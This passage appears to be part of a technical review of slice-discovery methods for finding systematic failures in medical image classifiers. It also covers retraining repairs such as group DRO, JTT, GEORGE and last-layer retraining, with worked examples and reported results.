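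The outliers could still be useful as a warning. The classifiers did worse on them than on the full test set in seven of nine combinations of disease and test collection. The AUC was 0.086 lower on average, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 lower for images flagged by two existing methods for detecting unusual inputs. (Halimi and colleagues report 0.103, 0.077 and 0.053 because they average the absolute changes, so improvements also add to the average.) On new images from CheXpert, the collection used to train the classifiers, performance was not noticeably worse on the outliers.

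The claim about embeddings is less well supported. Halimi and colleagues cite theoretical work on why networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, but they don't run an embedding-based slice discovery method on the same classifiers. If a difference between two scanners had no effect on a classifier's features, it couldn't change the predictions or cause errors. A more plausible version is that noise hides the signs of disease, so the features of a sick lung look like those of a healthy one and don't separately encode the noise. The X-ray groups from CLIP did reflect how staff took the images, but CLIP is an outside network that was never trained to ignore the view. Running both approaches on the same images would show whether frequency clusters find failures that embeddings miss.

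### What a hospital could do with the groups

Domino doesn't need access to a classifier's internals, so a hospital with labelled images can use it to audit a commercial product. Radiology reports may also help explain the results. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) added reports and image metadata to Domino's embedding and looked for words more common among errors than among correct predictions.

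They tested this on chest X-rays with planted weaknesses. For a weakness on side views, precision-at-10 was 0.62 using images alone and 0.76 with metadata added, an unsurprising improvement because the metadata record the view. For a weakness caused by wrong labels on frontal views, images alone scored 0.67, the same as the share of all misclassified images that were frontal. The word "portable" appeared repeatedly in the explanations, which was a useful clue because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays.

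In *SEG4SEG*, Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) extended slice discovery to medical segmentation, where a model outlines structures in an image. They report that slice discovery can identify systematic errors there too.

After an audit, the hospital could assign new patients to the discovered groups and send those in groups where the model performs poorly to a specialist. It could also monitor changes in how common each group is. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that a model validated on all ages may end up used mainly for elderly people. Each patient would still resemble patients in the validation data, so an alarm for unusual images could miss the change.

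Using a group's profile to decide whom to refer is riskier. Bissoto and colleagues suggest manual assessment for patients with the characteristics of A0, men with a high body mass index, because the classifier finds only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. They suggest the same for older patients, based on a BiomedCLIP group with a sensitivity of 17%. But when they break down results by recorded attribute, sensitivity is 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40 and 45% for those over 60, compared with 47% overall. A referral rule based on either attribute alone would mostly select patients for whom the classifier works about as well as usual. The hospital would have to refer the actual members of the discovered group, or first check the rule on all patients who match it.

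### What clinical review has to add

Clinicians have to work out what the members of a group share, whether the labels are right, and how much harm the errors could do. Bissoto and colleagues recommend a different response for each kind of cause. If the cause is medically relevant, such as age, developers may need to recalibrate the model for that group. If the cause distorts the image, the patient may need another X-ray. If the model relies on a shortcut such as a pacemaker, developers can retrain it. When experts can't find a cause, the hospital can still refer members of the group to a specialist and keep their images as a difficult test set for later versions of the model.

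Choosing between these responses requires evidence about causes, which a difference in accuracy doesn't provide. Pfohl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Challenges to the Interpretation of Disaggregated Evaluations of Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend that evaluators state their causal assumptions and control for confounding when they compare subgroups. For example, a developer in the drain study who saw only the gap between men and women might have collected more images of one sex, which would not have stopped the classifier from relying on drains.

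### Regulation and reporting guidelines

Bissoto and colleagues cite no law or guideline that specifically requires subgroup discovery. They say the TRIPOD+AI guideline for reporting prediction models stresses detailed subgroup analysis, while FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI stress systematic checks for bias. Developers can do both with predefined groups.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance throughout its lifetime, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems. Bissoto and colleagues argue that subgroup discovery would help manufacturers meet these obligations, but they present it as an addition to the usual demographic analysis.

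Many manufacturers don't publish even that analysis. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved medical AI devices, which found that manufacturers reported patients' race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of devices and reported on age subgroups for fewer than 19%.

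## Using discovered slices to retrain a model

The right repair for a slice depends on why the model fails on it. If the slice is rare, the developer can collect more examples. For a slice with 100 of 10,000 training images, collecting 400 more raises its share of the loss from 1% to about 5%. Counting each of the original 100 five times gives the same share but adds no new images, so the network may memorise the ones it has.

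If the labels are wrong, someone has to correct them before retraining. Sohoni and colleagues suggest looking at a few images from each GEORGE cluster instead of searching the whole training set for mistakes. A developer who knows the size of the rarest subclass could also discard any badly performing cluster smaller than that. In tests on handwritten digits with randomly corrupted labels, GEORGE with small clusters removed still had worst-subclass accuracy 3 points higher than standard training (ERM). This worked only when each superclass had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had members. Discarding small clusters would also remove a rare subclass that nobody knew about.

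When the labels are sound and no more examples are available, the developer can change how training weights the existing ones.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group. If group g has n_g training examples, its average loss under a model with parameters θ is

L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the examples in g,

and the objective is

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ).

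Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to train large networks on this objective. An earlier algorithm put its emphasis on whichever group currently had the highest loss, which could make training unstable. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for each group and shifts the weights gradually. One round has three steps:

1. Multiply each weight by exp(η × L_g), where η sets how fast the weights move.
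2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust θ to reduce Σ q_g L_g(θ).

In practice, each round uses a small batch of examples. Take the invented set of 10,000 chest scans, in which 80% of the diseased patients have a drain, and suppose the losses are as below. With equal starting weights and η = 0.5, one round gives:

| Group | Share of data | Loss | Weight before | Weight after |
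|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, drain | 4.0% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Diseased, no drain | 1.0% | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Healthy, drain | 1.9% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Healthy, no drain | 93.1% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The untreated patients start with 25% of the weight here, compared with 1% under ERM, and they gain more as long as their loss stays above the others'.

This scheme can fail if a large network memorises the training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and the weights have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on the bird and hair-colour tasks used to test GEORGE.

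| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

The penalty makes ERM worse. A network that can't fit everything has to give something up, and ERM gives up the smallest group.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 water birds on land, while it would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

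A simpler alternative is to weight each group by the inverse of its size and keep the weights fixed. In the same study, this did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% compared with 91.4%) and somewhat less well on CelebA (83.3% compared with 88.9%). On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Fixed weights depend only on group size, so they can overemphasise a small group that is easy to classify.

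### GEORGE's second step

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but under hidden stratification those labels are missing. GEORGE uses its clusters as the groups when it trains a new network. It then assigns the validation images to the same clusters and keeps the version of the network that performs best on its worst cluster. The whole procedure takes two to three times as long as ERM.

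The table compares performance on the worst subclass. The figures for ISIC, the skin-lesion data, are AUCs on two overlapping groups of benign lesions.

| Data | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | about 91% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, no coloured patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, biopsied | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

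Sohoni and colleagues (2020) report that GEORGE reduced worst-subclass error by an average of 22% in relative terms, compared with 51% for group DRO with true labels. GEORGE's error on Waterbirds fell from 36.7% to 23.8%, a 35% reduction. The 22% average matches the table if the ISIC result used is the one for biopsied lesions, and on the same basis the 51% implies the Waterbirds figure of about 91%. The gain of "up to 22 percentage points" in the abstract is separate from the Waterbirds result. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA.

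Poor clusters explain much of the gap between 22% and 51%. CelebA is the clearest example. The cluster meant to capture blond men consisted mostly of women, so raising its weight mostly gave more weight to women, and GEORGE achieved 27% of the improvement possible with true labels. When Sohoni and colleagues used the much purer clusters from pretrained BiT embeddings, worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%, which is 96% of the possible improvement, with the same training method but different groups. Overall accuracy fell to 91.5%.

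Even the 13-point gain from the original CelebA clusters may have little to do with the clusters themselves. According to the appendix, GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with group DRO run on the two superclasses or on random groups. Blond people are a minority in the data, so giving the two hair colours equal attention probably helps by itself.

BiT did worse on the other three datasets, so it isn't a general remedy. Using more clusters isn't one either. On U-MNIST, worst-subclass accuracy was 96.3% with five clusters per superclass but 90.8% with a hundred, which is below ERM. With that many clusters, group DRO optimizes for fragments of subclasses.

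The clusters can't explain the result on ISIC, because true labels didn't help there either. Group DRO barely reduced even the training loss on the images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that the lesions in these images are inherently harder to classify.

### Retraining without finding slices

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces JTT, a method that doesn't use clustering. JTT first trains a network by ERM for a limited time, so that it learns the easy patterns but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each example that the first network got wrong repeated several times.

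| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO without group labels for the training data. The list worked because it overrepresented the failing group. Water birds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the list. The particular images hardly mattered, since swapping each one for a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

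Last-layer retraining takes less compute because it keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final layer, usually on data in which the groups are balanced. This can work because an ERM network's features may still contain the useful signal even when its predictions follow a shortcut, as Li and colleagues note in introducing CAPRA. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the features on one part of the training data and the final layer on another. Nguyen reports that this compares well with group DRO and JTT, and it adds only one setting, the share of labels that goes to each part.

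Neither approach describes the failure. JTT's list for CelebA contained 95% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it, too few for the pattern to stand out. The developer gets a better model without learning what was wrong with the old one, and so can't collect the right images or judge whether the weakness matters. JTT may also repeat wrongly labelled examples, because a network that has learned the general pattern won't predict their incorrect labels. Last-layer retraining requires the developer to know what the groups are in order to balance them.

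### Repairs with LADDER and GH-ESD

LADDER, from Ghosh and colleagues, combines its language-based search with a form of last-layer retraining. It scores validation images by how well they match each slice's hypothesis, fine-tunes a separate classifier for each hypothesis on the highest- and lowest-scoring images, and combines the classifiers' predictions. *GH-ESD* (2026) reran this repair and compared it with repairs based on three other discovery methods, including FACTS, an embedding-based method from 2023. For those three, it retrained a single final layer on the images that best and least matched any discovered slice. The table also gives the precision-at-10 of each method's slices. *GH-ESD* took these figures from earlier papers for every method except its own.

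| Method | Waterbirds, precision | Waterbirds, worst group after repair | CelebA, precision | CelebA, worst group after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 0.86 | 89.6% | 0.85 | 87.8% |
| Domino | 1.00 | 89.8% | 0.90 | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 88.9% | 0.90 | 60.0% |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 90.4% | 1.00 | 88.2% |

GH-ESD ranked first on both datasets, but its lead over LADDER was within the variation between the ten runs, as were all the differences on Waterbirds. Slice precision was a poor predictor of how well retraining worked. FACTS and Domino found equally precise slices on CelebA, but the models retrained with them differed by almost 23 points. The precision of the ten best matches in a slice is weak evidence about the larger set of images used for retraining.

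The same team also repaired an object detector that missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They scored how well each COCO training image matched this description, marked the strong matches, and fine-tuned the detector with a version of group DRO. Average precision on bicycles was 27.2 before the repair, 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images, and 33.6 after the slice-based repair.

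The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the slice. The slice-based repair used a learning rate five times that of ordinary fine-tuning. Its group weights also hardly changed. With η = 0.00001 and about 2,000 rounds, a group whose loss was always 1 higher than another's would end with only 2% more weight. The method therefore kept the weights nearly equal throughout for groups defined by object type and the presence of a match. Equal weights would favour bicycles over more common objects even without the slice. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much the detector improved on the hidden ones.

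For three of the training methods that Li and colleagues combined with CAPRA, these are the worst-group accuracies without and with its inferred groups:

| Training method | Retina | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 51.5% → 69.9% | 20.5% → 33.2% | 48.1% → 61.4% |
| JTT | 60.3% → 73.2% | 27.6% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 66.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.7% → 70.4% | 26.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% |

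The group DRO gains look large partly because the starting accuracy was low. On skin lesions, balanced accuracy over all patients rose from 33.8% to 72.9%, far more than a better choice of groups would normally produce. On chest X-rays, adding the groups to last-layer retraining lowered balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

A model that no longer benefits from one shortcut may rely more on another. In an invented example, a chest X-ray classifier can use both drains and heart-monitor cables. Among the diseased patients, 400 have a drain and 100 don't. Cables appear in half of those with a drain, 90% of those without one, and 30% of healthy people, so 58% of diseased patients have cables. If the developer gives patients with and without drains equal total weight, that figure rises to 70%, while the figure for healthy people stays at 30%.

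Cables are now a stronger sign of disease, and their absence is a stronger sign of health. Of the diseased patients, 200 (40%) have a drain but no cables. The drain no longer helps the classifier detect their disease, and the missing cables shift its predictions further toward healthy. The classifier may well do better on the slice the developer set out to fix and worse on these patients.

One option is to define groups by both shortcuts at once, so that group DRO covers every combination. But the groups shrink quickly as their number grows, from eight with two labels and two shortcuts to 64 with five shortcuts. In the example, only ten diseased patients have neither a drain nor cables, and a network can memorise ten images. The developer also has to know about both shortcuts.

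The other reply is to run slice discovery again on the retrained model, which might find the patients without cables. Repair then becomes a cycle, and each round needs test data that the previous round didn't use. There is some evidence from JTT that the rounds shouldn't be too short. When Liu and colleagues updated the list of errors every 10 epochs (passes through the training data), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 77.1%. Updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%.

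### Choosing the final model

Developers have to choose among models trained with different settings and stopping points, and choosing by average accuracy can undo the improvement from retraining. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings that way, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those of ERM with settings chosen for worst-group accuracy. JTT therefore still depends on group labels for validation, even though it doesn't use them in training.

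The method needs few labelled validation images. On Waterbirds, 119 worked as well as the full set, but half that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 were enough.

GEORGE's clusters can replace true subclasses in deciding when to stop training, with mixed results. On Waterbirds, stopping based on the worst cluster gave a worst-subclass accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 83.8% when using the true subclasses. The cluster-based result rose to 83.3% when the validation set gave rare subclasses more weight. On CelebA, the retrained model scored 70.8% on its worst cluster but only 53.7% on its worst subclass, so a developer without subclass labels would have greatly overestimated how well retraining had worked. GEORGE also relied indirectly on group labels for both datasets, because its training settings came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had chosen them using worst-group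 accuracy.

For CAPRA, Li and colleagues compromise by keeping every version whose balanced accuracy is within one standard error of the best, then choosing among these by performance on the worst group in a small set with recorded attributes. This rule limits how much overall performance the developer can give up, but it still needs labels for the right attribute. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer has to know about a spurious correlation before anyone can label the groups it creates. A slice with a tested description can provide that knowledge. If slice discovery leads a radiologist to suspect chest drains, labelling drains in a few hundred validation images is enough to start comparing models on untreated patients, however the models were trained.
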